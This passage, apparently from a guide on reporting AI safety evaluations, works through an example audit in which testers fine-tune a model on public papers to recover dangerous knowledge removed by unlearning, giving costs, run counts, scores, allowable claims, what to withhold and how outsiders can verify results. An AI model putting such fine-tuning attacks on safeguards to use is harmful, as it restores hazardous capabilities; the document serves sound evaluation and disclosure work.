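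| Tokens | 10 million | 300 million | 10 billion |
| Steps | about 150 | about 4,600 | about 153,000 |
| FLOP per run | 1.8 × 10^18 | 5.4 × 10^19 | 1.8 × 10^21 |
| GPU-hours per run | 1.25 | 37.5 | 1,250 |
| Cost per run | $3.75 | $112.50 | $3,750 |
| Runs | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| Cost of all runs | $150 | $2,250 | $15,000 |
| Best fill-in score | 34% | 43% | 55% |
| General test, same run | 69% | 67% | 65% |
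| Runs that met the success condition | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Best fill-in score, research model | 31% | 37% | 52% |

The runs on the release candidate cost $17,400 in total. Repeating the whole search on the research model, so that both models get the same number of attempts, doubles the cost to $34,800. Prompts and weight edits never got the release candidate above 32%, and short runs on Wikipedia text left it at 29%.

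The claim is false. The attack cost $23,400, including the $6,000 for papers, which is within the group's $25,000 budget. To check that the best long run had recovered more than the ability to do well on the test, the microbiologist graded 100 written answers from each model without knowing which model had written them. The attacked model got 38 right, the original 46 and the release candidate 4.

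After the long runs, the research model was only 3 points behind the release candidate, about one standard error of the difference, so most of the recovered knowledge probably came from the new text. After the medium runs, the gap was 6 points, or about two standard errors, so the unlearning had probably left a little of the knowledge in the weights. A developer who wanted a stronger safeguard would gain little from better unlearning, because training on the same papers could add the knowledge to a model that never had it.

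The best of the long runs had reached 46% at its 1.25-billion-token checkpoint and 50% at 2.5 billion, so the cheapest successful attack found cost about $940 in computing. The exact crossing point is uncertain because 46% is within the margin of error of the threshold. Someone with the testers' papers and settings could repeat the attack for that price, but finding it took $23,400 and 60 working days.

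The audit may claim:

> Three of four fine-tuning runs on 10 billion tokens restored at least half of the removed knowledge. Each run cost $3,750 in computing. None of the 60 runs on up to 300 million tokens restored that much, although the testers knew the unlearning method and had 20,000 public papers. In the best medium run, the score was still rising, with a gain of 4 points over the last doubling of training tokens.

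It may not claim:

> Restoring the subject takes more than 300 million tokens of training.

The second statement covers every possible attack, but the audit tried only some. Even for the attacks it tried, 20 failures with randomly drawn settings are compatible with a success rate of up to 14%. The developer also can't drop the original claim and publish only the failed runs as a success. McCaslin and colleagues ask for a statement of the conditions that would falsify a conclusion, and this audit met those conditions.

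### What to withhold, and how readers can check the rest

Publishing everything would show any reader how to carry out the attack. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department, lists three things evaluators may have reason to withhold: datasets with safety-critical information, findings about attacks that would help malicious people, and test questions that could leak into training data. In the example, that would cover the list of papers, the exact settings of the successful runs and the 1,200 questions. The altered weights should also stay private, because an attacker who had them would not need to do any of the work.

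The size of the attack is much less sensitive. An attacker learns little from the number of runs, the tokens, the chip time, the testers' experience, the type of attack and all the scores, including the failures, beyond that the attack is possible. Readers need these details to judge how hard the testers tried, and can use them to check the arithmetic, so if a developer withholds them too, readers have to take the results on trust.

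McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving the full details of sensitive parts to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and printing that body's statement in the report. They also want the report to include at least one sample question, with the dangerous parts blacked out. Their mock example gives the length of each missing passage and the question's difficulty relative to the others, so readers can still see what sort of knowledge the test requires.

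Besides reading the files, an independent body can repeat some of the runs. In the example, it could repeat all 40 short runs for $150 and one successful long run for $3,750. The scores won't match exactly, because training varies from run to run, but they should fall within the range the auditor reported.

The auditor can also prove that nobody moved the threshold by publishing a cryptographic hash of the specification and the secret questions before the first run. Anyone who later receives the files can recompute the hash and check that it matches. The files should include a long random string so that outsiders can't use the hash to test guesses about their contents. A match shows only that the specification and questions didn't change, so it can't replace repeating some of the runs.

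Readers without access to the files could still repeat a harmless version of the audit. The developer would use the same unlearning method to remove a subject such as medieval history from the same model. The auditor would then try to recover that subject and publish every document, setting and question used in the attack. Resistance in one subject is weak evidence of resistance in another, but other researchers could try to beat the published attack. If they did so easily, they would have good reason to doubt the confidential one.
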